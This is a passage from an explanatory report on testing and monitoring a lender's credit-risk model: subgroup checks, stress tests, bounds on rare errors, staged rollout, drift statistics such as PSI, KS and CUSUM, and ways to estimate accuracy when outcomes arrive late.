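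### Looking below the average

Good overall results can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose the replacement model performs like this on the lender's test loans:

| | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 500 | 60 (12%) | 25 (5%) |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 230 (2.9%) | 265 (3.3%) |
| All borrowers | 8,500 | 290 (3.4%) | 290 (3.4%) |

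If the model predicts about a 12% chance of default for each borrower with a short credit history, the lender will refuse all of them, even though as a group they default at half the rate its rule allows. The model still looks perfectly calibrated overall because it slightly underestimates the risk of the other borrowers, who outnumber this group sixteen to one.

Breck and colleagues note that a model's accuracy could rise by 1% worldwide while falling by 50% in one country. For each important group, they suggest limiting both the error rate and how much it may worsen compared with the previous model. This only works if someone thinks of the right groups. A Google team working on speech told them that its system could not be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers". When Breck and colleagues asked whether it worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team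 agreed that it had not considered the question.

Small groups also produce uncertain results. With 25 defaults among 500 borrowers, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%, so a prediction of 12% is clearly wrong. With 2 defaults among 50, the plausible range is about 0.5% to 14%, so the validator could not rule out the same prediction. The lender might then need to collect more cases before using the model on that group.

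### Changing the inputs

In a sensitivity test, the validator makes a small change and checks how much the results differ. For example, applicants may exaggerate their income a little, so the validator could raise every income by 5%. If monthly refusals fall from 1,500 to 1,480, exaggeration hardly matters. If they fall to 1,100, the lender should verify incomes before relying on the model.

A stress test checks how a model performs under a severe but plausible change. For example, the validator could lower the bureau scores of a tenth of applicants by 140 points, roughly the drop many student-loan borrowers saw in 2025, and count the extra refusals. To test a change in the mix of applicants, the validator can re-weight existing results to match the expected mix, without collecting new data. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this method, which the lender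 could have used to forecast the extra defaults from its advertising campaign.

Behavioural tests change an input and state in advance how the output should respond. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) set out three kinds for language software, and they carry over easily to lending:

| Test | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with a known answer | A high earner with no debts and a clean record should score well below 10% |
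| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Writing an income as "36,000" or "36000" should give the same risk |
| Directional expectation: a change that should move the output one way | Adding three missed payments should not lower the risk |

Invariance and directional tests do not require outcomes. The lender can therefore run them even on the 1,500 applicants it refuses each month.

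Stating the right expectation is the hard part. In the Nykredit model that used daily balances, having more available funds about three months earlier raised a borrower's predicted risk if current funds were the same. Brunholm and colleagues explain that such a borrower's funds have been falling, which is a bad sign. A validator who assumed that more money in an account should never raise risk would have wrongly failed the model.

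Validators can also introduce a fault deliberately to check whether their tests detect it. Shoeibi and colleagues used a fixed rule to alter up to 9.2% of the recorded outcomes in the LendingClub data. Their test for a changed relationship between inputs and defaults responded clearly only to the largest alteration, and only for one of three model types. They concluded that their otherwise reassuring results could not rule out smaller changes.

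### What a clean record shows about rare errors

Some errors are rare but serious. Suppose the lender also uses software to read incomes from payslips, and the software might misread 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. If the validator checks 300 payslips and finds no such mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

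(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact figures as 29 error-free cases to support a rate below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. A single error among 3,000 payslips would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean ten misread incomes a month at this lender.

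A clean test record is much better evidence about common errors than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for safety tests of language models, but the arithmetic applies to any test. A run of 520 cases without an error is about 14 times as likely if the error rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish between the two lower rates.

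All of this assumes the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Lonkar points out that invoices from one supplier may share the same problems. Payslips from one employer may too. Suppose the 3,000 payslips come from 100 employers, 30 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors at the same employer. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9. The validator then has the equivalent of about 770 independent payslips, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 4 in 1,000. If the software gets either all of an employer's payslips right or all of them wrong, there are effectively only 100 cases, and the limit is 30 in 1,000.

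Borrowers' defaults tend to be correlated because they share an economy. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, considered 300 borrowers with no defaults in a year. If defaults are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the default rate is 0.99%. With the lowest correlation that international bank capital rules then assumed for companies, the limit rises to 2.78%, because a good year for the economy could explain the absence of defaults. Adding more borrowers from the same year would do little to rule this out.

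### Releasing in stages

Past data cannot reveal every problem with a live system, so the next step is usually shadow running. The new model scores each live application alongside the old one, but only the old model's score is used to make decisions. If a lender runs both models on 10,000 applicants over a month and they lead to different decisions for 400, staff can check those cases for patterns, such as missing incomes, but they cannot learn in a month which model was right.

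In a limited rollout, the new model starts by deciding a small share of cases, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. At 5%, it would decide 500 of the lender's applications a month, enough to reveal a broken data feed or a jump in refusals while few people are affected. The lender could not use so few cases to compare the models' accuracy, because about 425 loans would produce only 14 or 15 defaults, and those would take a year to appear.

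The lender should therefore choose rollback criteria that it can measure quickly, and write them down beforehand. It might restore the old model if the refusal rate falls outside 12% to 18%, or if more than 2% of incomes are missing. Breck and colleagues advise teams to practise rolling back when there is no emergency. Restoring the old model does not reverse refusals already issued, so the plan should also say who will reconsider those applications.

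### From the ML Test Score to current practice

The checklist by Breck and colleagues has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. Its final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with 5, 4 and 6 points in the first three groups but 1 in monitoring would score 1, which the checklist associates with possible "serious holes in reliability". No test was used by more than 80% of the teams interviewed, even at a company with a strong testing culture.

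The software that large companies use to release models now includes many of these checks. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the company's practice in October 2025, when its platform supported more than 400 uses of machine learning and many models were retrained daily or weekly. Uber requires tests on past production data. Shadow running covers more than 75% of critical uses that make live predictions. New versions start with a small share of traffic, and the platform automatically restores the previous version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed set limits.

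A credit model that quickly returned the wrong probabilities would not set off those triggers, although Uber also monitors the quality of predictions during a rollout. The company has its own successor to the ML Test Score, which measures how many models have been evaluated recently, how many are actively monitored, how many releases went through shadow running and how much of the code has tests. This score shows whether the checks are in place, and a separate one covers accuracy and drift. Uber reports that problems that used to last for days now surface within hours, but it gives no figures on how many bad releases the checks have prevented.

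### What a pass supports

If the replacement model passes, the lender can say that the model predicted default within the agreed limits on loans made in November 2025 to people the old model had approved. The lender needs further grounds to extend that result to future applicants. Kaur lists three conditions: the test must include enough cases, the cases must represent those the system will handle in use, and good performance must carry over to cases outside the test.

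The lender's 8,500 loans are enough to estimate an overall default rate, but they are less representative because they include nobody whom the old model refused. The new model might approve 200 of those people a month, and a high AUC on the November loans does not measure how well it predicts their defaults.

A pass also depends on which outcome the lender recorded. Shoeibi and colleagues describe a recorded default as a proxy for credit risk, not a direct measure of creditworthiness. The tests measure how well the model predicts recorded defaults, not whether default within twelve months is the right outcome to predict.

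## How does monitoring detect that inputs or outputs have changed?

Once the replacement model is live, the lender has to wait a year to learn how well it predicts default. Until then, the lender can monitor the applications going into the model and the scores coming out. Simple rules catch broken data, and statistical tests catch subtler changes by comparing recent applications with reference data.

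### Checking for broken data

Many faults that monitoring finds are mundane. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online retailers and technology firms. Faulty data was the most common kind of failure and came up in six of the seven groups. One team took a few months to notice that a filter in its code was discarding a quarter of its data. Another saw that its model was handling far fewer requests than usual and traced the drop to an input that was arriving empty.

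The lender can run the schema from its pre-release tests on live data too, and add a few rules about delivery:

| Check | Rule at the lender | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No more than 2% of incomes missing | The income supplier's feed fails for some applicants |
| Range | Median income between 30,000 and 45,000 | Incomes arrive as monthly figures |
| Freshness | Bureau data no more than two days old | The bureau feed stops updating |
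| Volume | Between 250 and 420 applications a day | A filter drops valid applications |

Software can generate some of these rules. TensorFlow Data Validation, an example given by Naveed and colleagues, learns a schema from past data and flags new data that doesn't match it.

A stale feed is easy to miss because old data looks normal. If the lender's copy of the bureau data stopped updating in March, April's applicants would still have plausible scores with the usual spread. A statistical comparison with the reference data would show nothing wrong, so the lender has to check the date on the data.

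Rules can also cover outputs. One team in the focus groups knew that its model normally gave positive predictions in about 5% of cases, and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign of a problem with the population or the model. But only two of the seven groups had written rules of this kind. Most relied on people noticing odd results. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one participant told Leest and colleagues.

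### Setting up a statistical comparison

A gradual rise in the share of low earners would pass every rule in the table, because each income would still be plausible. To detect it, the lender has to choose reference data, a window of recent data, a measure of the difference between them, and a threshold for the alarm.

Comparing each month with the previous one is convenient but misses slow changes. The share of low earners could grow by one percentage point a month, or twelve points in a year, without setting off an alarm.

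The window could be a day, with about 330 applications, or a month, with 10,000. A daily comparison can reveal a sudden fault the next morning. A monthly comparison can detect much smaller changes, but it reveals them later and dilutes recent faults. If the income feed breaks on the 24th, only about a quarter of that month's applications are affected.

Commercial tools bundle these steps. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that monitors deployed models for several kinds of drift and alerts their owners, who still need to understand what the alerts mean.

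### The population stability index

Banks most often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the reference data into bins and compares the share of cases expected in each bin, e, with the share it now observes, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose the lender sorts its reference applicants by predicted risk and cuts them into five equal groups. This month's applicants are riskier:

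| Predicted risk | Expected (e) | Observed (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.135** |

A bin adds to the total whether its share rises or falls, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. The products also show which bins contribute most. Here, about half the total comes from the drop in low-risk applicants.

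By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring, which did not derive them from statistical theory. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead. The lender's 0.135 falls in the middle band under either set of cut-offs.

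The population stability index (PSI) is unreliable when a bin is nearly empty. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one bin can dominate the total and cause false alarms. For example, if a bin that used to hold 5% of applicants now holds one in 10,000, that bin alone adds 0.31 to the index. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the PSI is infinite if a bin is empty. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for data with small categories. This related measure stays finite when a bin is empty.

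### Why the customary cut-offs mislead

Two samples from the same population will differ a little by chance, so their PSI will be above zero even if nothing has changed. The amount depends on the number of bins, B, and the sizes of the reference sample, N, and the current sample, M.

When a is close to e, ln(a/e) is roughly (a − e)/e, so each bin contributes about (a − e)²/e. Under no change, the average value of (a − e)² is e(1 − e)(1/N + 1/M). Dividing by e leaves (1 − e)(1/N + 1/M), and because the shares e add up to 1, the sum of (1 − e) over all bins is B − 1. Therefore:

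average PSI under no change ≈ (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M)

Ba gives the full distribution: PSI divided by (1/N + 1/M) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The lender can use this to find the value that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. With ten bins and a reference of 100,000 applications, the figures are:

| Current sample | Average PSI, no change | Exceeded 5% of the time, no change |
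|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 330 (a day) | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 (a month) | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The PSI for a batch of 50 applications would usually exceed the 0.1 cut-off even if nothing had changed. In a month's data, a PSI of 0.01 is far below the cut-off but almost certainly reflects a real change. The 0.135 in the five-bin example is overwhelming evidence of a change if it comes from 10,000 applications, but with only 40, chance alone would produce a value that high about a quarter of the time.

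Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million data sets for each combination of sample size and number of bins. With 50 borrowers and no change in the population, the population stability index (PSI) reached 0.25, the threshold for rebuilding the model, in 2% of cases with five bins and 24% with ten. A moderate change, with a true PSI of 0.1, triggered a rebuild with ten bins 55% of the time for 50 borrowers and almost never for 500. They count the result for 500 borrowers as a failure to detect the change, which is a little harsh, because a true PSI of 0.1 should not trigger a rebuild. But the same change in the population should not lead to opposite decisions depending on the size of the loan book.

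If the reference sample contains only 50 cases, PSI averages at least 0.18 even when nothing has changed, however many new applications the lender collects. Ba also warns against treating a small reference sample as exact. With five bins and two samples of equal size, doing so raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%.

Replacing the fixed cut-offs with a significance test solves the problem for small samples, but in large samples the test can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a sample of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would care about such a change.

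A better approach, suggested by Potgieter and colleagues, is to decide how large a shift is tolerable and then test whether the actual shift exceeds it. They also relate that tolerance to losses. If no risk band's share of borrowers changes by more than δ, the average default rate changes by at most δ times the sum of the bands' default rates. Suppose the lender has five bands with default rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, totaling 20%. A tolerance of five percentage points then limits the change in the average default rate to one percentage point, or 85 extra defaults among 8,500 loans. This limit holds only if the default rate within each band stays the same, so it does not cover concept drift.

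### Two alternatives to bins

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples without sorting them into bins. For every possible income, it compares the share of applicants below that income in each sample, and it takes the largest gap. For example, if 40% of reference applicants earn less than 30,000 and 46% of current ones do, the gap at that income is six percentage points. With a month of applications, chance would produce a largest gap above 1.4 points only 5% of the time, so a six-point gap would clearly trigger an alarm. With a single day's applications, the threshold is about 7.5 points, so the same gap would not trigger one.

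The KS test suits quantities with a natural order, such as income, but is hard to apply to categories such as "branch", "online" and "phone". It also tests one input at a time, so it can't detect a change in how inputs combine. For example, it would miss the largest debts moving from high earners to low earners if the distributions of income and debt each stayed the same.

A classifier can find that kind of change. The lender labels 10,000 reference applications "old" and 10,000 recent ones "new", trains the classifier on half of them to tell the two apart, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy will be about 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy above 51% on the 10,000 test cases would be hard to explain by chance. Staff can then look at the applications the classifier most confidently labelled "new" to see how they differ.

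The classifier may also find differences that don't matter. An application number that rises over time would let it separate any two months perfectly, so *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) advises leaving such inputs out.

### Detecting small, lasting changes

All of these methods compare one batch of data at a time. A sequential detector adds up evidence from day to day, so it can detect a change too small to stand out in any single batch. One of the simplest is CUSUM (cumulative sum).

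Suppose the lender normally refuses 15% of applications. With 330 applications a day, the daily rate varies by about two percentage points from chance alone. Let r be the day's refusal rate in percent and S the running total:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + r − 16)

The lender raises an alarm when S exceeds 10. On a normal day r − 16 averages −1, so S stays near zero. If the refusal rate rises to 17% and stays there, S grows by about one point a day and triggers the alarm after about ten days. A daily limit of 21% would have a similarly low false-alarm rate, but would take nearly six weeks on average to detect the same change.

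CUSUM detects only the change it is set up to find. This version does not detect a fall in refusals, which would require a second total, and it is slow to detect a rise of less than one point. It would also miss a change in who gets refused if the overall rate stayed the same. Another sequential detector, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), does not need a target rate. It keeps a stretch of recent values and checks for a point where the average before differs from the average after by more than chance would explain. When it finds one, it signals a change and discards the older values.

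### Too many alarms

Suppose a larger lender's model has 200 inputs, or features, and the lender tests each one daily at the 1% level. Even if nothing changes, the lender should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. If the tests are independent, at least one false alarm will occur on 87% of days, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87. If one real fault occurs each month and the tests catch all twelve, fewer than 2% of alarms are real.

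Staff who get dozens of false alarms for each real fault tend to stop investigating them. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, describes this as alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore the alerts or switch them off.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.01/200 = 0.00005, and false alarms occur on about one day in a hundred. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. In a KS test on 330 applications, the smallest gap that triggers an alarm rises from about 9 percentage points to 13.

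The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ba recommends for monitoring many features, is less strict. The lender ranks the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank/200 × 0.05. It flags the feature with that p-value and every feature ranked before it. For example, if the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.002, it is below its limit of 10/200 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the lender flags at least ten features. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features to at most 5% if the tests are independent. Often they aren't, because one broken feed can affect many features at once.

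Practitioners also reduce false alarms by combining signals. One team that spoke to Leest and colleagues acts on a shift only when several measures move together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. The lender could use the same rule to ignore a change in incomes that did not affect its scores, but it would then miss changes that cancel out. For example, du Pisanie and colleagues describe two inputs drifting in opposite directions, one raising predicted risk and the other lowering it, while the average prediction stays the same.

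*Augur* (2022) proposes choosing the metrics and thresholds before release by studying how simulated drift affects the model. The lender could reuse its stress tests for this. If lowering bureau scores barely changes refusals until the PSI of the scores reaches 0.05, then 0.05 is a more useful threshold for that input than 0.1 or 0.25.

### How the detectors compare

An early systematic comparison, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered the pictures in various ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing most examples of one digit, and varied both the strength of the change and the share of images affected. The best method was to run KS tests on the outputs of an existing image classifier, with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a change:

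| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the existing classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| New classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The size of the change mattered more than the choice of method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large changes but 14% of small ones. The result is encouraging for organisations that already monitor their models' outputs. However, image classifiers produce a score for each of several categories, while the lender's model produces a single number in which changes can cancel out.

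Singh tested five detectors on US census data with 14 features, simulating 30 days of monitoring with no real change. With a threshold of 0.2 and ten bins, the PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. It gave none with 300 or more. The formula for the average PSI predicts this pattern. KS tests averaged less than half a day with false alarms per month at every batch size.

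Singh then gradually raised people's ages over ten days, with 200 records a day. For a rise of 20 years, KS tests raised an alarm on 90% of the days, the PSI on 84% and a classifier on 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features at once, never detected the rise, probably because only one of the 14 features had changed.

Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the published counts for KS tests are identical with and without it. Fourteen uncorrected tests at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about half of all days, so the software probably applied the correction in both versions.

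Neither experiment tested for concept drift, but Oda did, using simulated streams of 20,000 cases. Halfway through, the link between inputs and outcomes changed in some streams, only the inputs changed in others, and nothing changed in the rest. Some of the detectors tracked a model's errors, while one, D3, was a classifier that used only the inputs.

| Detector | What it watches | False-alarm rate | Missed changes |
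|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | 60% in one type of concept drift |
| DDM | Errors | 65% | 5% |
| Page–Hinkley (a relative of CUSUM) | Errors | 13% | 5% |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | All concept drift |
| Oda's own method | Inputs and outcomes | 0% | 0% |

When Oda made the Page–Hinkley detector cautious enough to give no false alarms, it missed every change in one of the two types of concept drift. Oda's own method made no mistakes in 40 runs, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent, and methods often do well on tests their inventors designed.

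*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. On one data set, the STUDD detector raised only 30 false alarms but missed 1,465 changes, while SCSD raised 1,650 false alarms and missed 25 changes. Since all these comparisons rely largely on changes the researchers created or selected, a lender should treat the rankings as a starting point and test the detectors on its own data.

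Detectors that monitor errors have a further disadvantage for the lender because, as *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) explains, they assume that outcomes are available immediately. Oda tested the method that uses both inputs and outcomes and found that delaying outcomes by 1,000 cases postponed the detection of concept drift by exactly 1,000 cases. At the lender, a twelve-month delay is about 102,000 loans.

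### Drift without lost accuracy, and lost accuracy without drift

A correct alarm means the lender's applicants have changed, but the model may still be accurate. In the advertising example, many more high-risk borrowers applied, and the model predicted each one's risk correctly. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar case with photographs of objects. Their tests easily distinguished pictures taken from the front half of a rotation from those taken from the back half, but the classifier was equally accurate on both.

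Retraining the model after such an alarm can be a waste. When only the inputs had changed in Oda's experiment, retraining used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. After one type of concept drift, it raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. *Matchmaker*, by Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, reports that two models at a large cloud provider lost up to 40% of their accuracy despite frequent retraining.

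Some changes in inputs harm predictions even though the borrowers themselves have not changed. du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new credit company enters the market and checks everyone's record for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to each file. Applicants now look riskier to the model than they are. The population stability index (PSI) would detect the change, but it would not show whether more people were really seeking credit, so someone would have to find out where the enquiries came from.

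The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous because it gives no warning. If rising interest rates or prices cause concept drift, defaults can climb while every input has a PSI of zero.

To find out whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone correctly label the cases that look most unlike the old data, then checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this required labelling only a small fraction of the cases. The method works for photographs, where a person can see what the object is, but not for new loan applications, which nobody can label until the outcomes are known.

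## How can accuracy be tracked when outcomes are late or missing?

A drift test can show the lender that its applicants have changed, but not how many of them will default. The lender needs outcomes for that, and they pose three problems. They can arrive late, as defaults do. They can be missing for some cases, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The decision can also change them, as when a hospital treats a patient because a model predicted deterioration. Waiting solves only the first problem, and the lender has to rely on estimates in the meantime.

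### Estimating accuracy from the model's own probabilities

A well-calibrated model's probabilities already contain an estimate of its accuracy. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, build a method on this idea called confidence-based performance estimation. The lender could use it on the day it scores a month's applications, counting each refusal as a prediction of default. Suppose the 1,500 applicants it refuses have a predicted risk of 20%:

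| Applicants | Predicted risk | Expected to default | Expected to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 approved | 2% | 130 | 6,370 |
| 2,000 approved | 8% | 160 | 1,840 |
| 1,500 refused | 20% | 300 | 1,200 |

Precision is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, here 300 out of 1,500, or 20%. Recall is the share of all would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses, here 300 out of 590, or 51%. The estimated accuracy is 85.1%, because 8,510 of the 10,000 decisions (300 + 6,370 + 1,840) match what the applicant would have done.

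The method also gives a range for the number of defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number among the 8,500 approved applicants should fall between about 258 and 322 in 95% of months. This range accounts only for chance, so if the predicted probabilities are wrong, the whole range will be too high or too low.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight public data sets, using batches of 500 cases. When the test cases came from the same source as the training data, the accuracy estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average. When they came from a different source, six of the eight estimates were within four points. The largest error, 31.6 points, was on ASSISTments, a data set from an online tutoring platform, where true accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%. The model's confidence scores were as high on the new data as before, but they had become badly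 calibrated.

Calibration can also fail for a rare category without much effect on the average. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate each category separately in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They report that this and other improvements reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world image classification tasks. Their tool is aimed mainly at changes in how images are acquired, such as a hospital's new scanner, which alters the picture but not the patient's disease.

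### Using a confidence threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, which does not need calibrated probabilities. Suppose the lender uses software to sort uploaded documents into payslips, bank statements and tax returns, and it sorts 900 of 1,000 test documents correctly. The lender finds the threshold that the software's confidence exceeds for exactly 900 of those documents, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 for only 840 of the next 1,000 documents, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

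The method assumes that the same threshold will still separate the right number of cases after the data change. This often holds on new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. But the average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the data set, when familiar categories contained kinds of animals or objects that the model had never seen.

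### Reweighting old outcomes

Importance weighting counts each case with a known outcome more or less heavily to match the current mix. In the advertising example, safer borrowers fell from 6,500 to 4,500 and riskier ones rose from 2,000 to 4,000, so each safer borrower in the reference data gets a weight of 4,500/6,500 = 0.69 and each riskier one a weight of 4,000/2,000 = 2. Applying these weights to the 130 defaults among safer borrowers and the 160 among riskier ones gives an estimate of 130 × 0.69 + 160 × 2 = 410 defaults, which is correct.

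When there are too many inputs to count groups, the lender can train a classifier to distinguish old applications from new ones, as in some drift tests, and convert the classifier's probabilities into weights. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives an old application a 75% chance of being new, that application's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

Importance weighting uses real outcomes, so the model's probabilities don't have to be right. But it requires that applicants with given characteristics default as often as before, and that the reference data include people like the new applicants. If the campaign brought in students and the lender had never lent to a student, there would be no student outcomes to reweight.

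Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, compared these methods on US census data, using 959 combinations of data set and model. They also tested their own method, PAPE, which uses importance weights to recalibrate the model's probabilities for the current mix. The table gives the average error, measured in units of the ordinary sampling variation in a batch of 2,000 cases:

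| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 (combines precision and recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Confidence-based estimation | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Sampling variation alone would produce an error of about 0.8, so the best three methods come fairly close to that limit. Average thresholded confidence, which did so well on photographs, was hardly better than assuming no change. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software, but it is still useful to know that some well-known methods did poorly. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, that the best estimator depends heavily on the case.

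The census data cover 2015 to 2018, when the link between people's characteristics and outcomes such as income probably changed little, so they are an easier test than data from a recession would be.

### Population changes and broken data look alike

Importance weighting can make an estimate worse if the data have changed because of a fault. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, users really did become less active. In another, the software failed to match half of the users to their listening records and entered zeros, so they only appeared inactive. The table shows how far each estimate of the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was from the truth:

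| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treated the unmatched users as truly inactive, and truly inactive users are much more likely to leave. Optimal transport instead assumes that only the recording has changed, so it pairs each new case with an old one and carries over the old outcome. When the users and the recording both changed, assuming no change worked better than either method.

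Leest and colleagues recommend recording which parts of the data pipeline have failed, then reproducing those failures, and any change in the population, on old cases with known outcomes. If a fault at the lender enters zero for existing debts in 30% of applications, engineers could set the debts to zero in 30% of last year's applications, run the model on them and compare its decisions with the known outcomes. This would also show how much accuracy the lender would recover by repairing the feed, which helps engineers decide what to repair first when several feeds are broken.

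### Why no method can work in every case

All of these methods share a limit, which two hypothetical worlds can illustrate. The lender receives the same 10,000 applications in both. In World A, the model's probabilities are correct. In World B, the odds of repayment have halved, as in the earlier example of concept drift.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, scores and refusals | Same | Same |
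| Estimated defaults among approved applicants | 290 | 290 |
| Actual defaults among approved applicants | 290 | 551 |

Without outcomes, a monitor receives the same data in World A and World B, so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because nothing in the applications distinguishes the two worlds.

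Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a monitor has perfect information about the old inputs and outcomes, and about the new inputs. It can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if this information, together with assumptions about the change, leaves just one possible relationship between the new inputs and their outcomes. No method therefore works for every kind of change.

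Two reasonable assumptions can lead to very different estimates of defaults. Suppose the number of riskier borrowers among the 8,500 rises from 2,000 to 2,200. If riskier and safer borrowers each default at their usual rates, the lender should expect 302 defaults. Alternatively, the share of borrowers who default may have risen, while the mix of riskier and safer borrowers stayed the same among defaulters and among repayers. Statisticians call this label shift. In the original data, 55% of defaulters and 22% of repayers were in the riskier group, so it would take about 900 defaulters to raise that group to 2,200. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that is correct under one of these assumptions must be wrong under the other.

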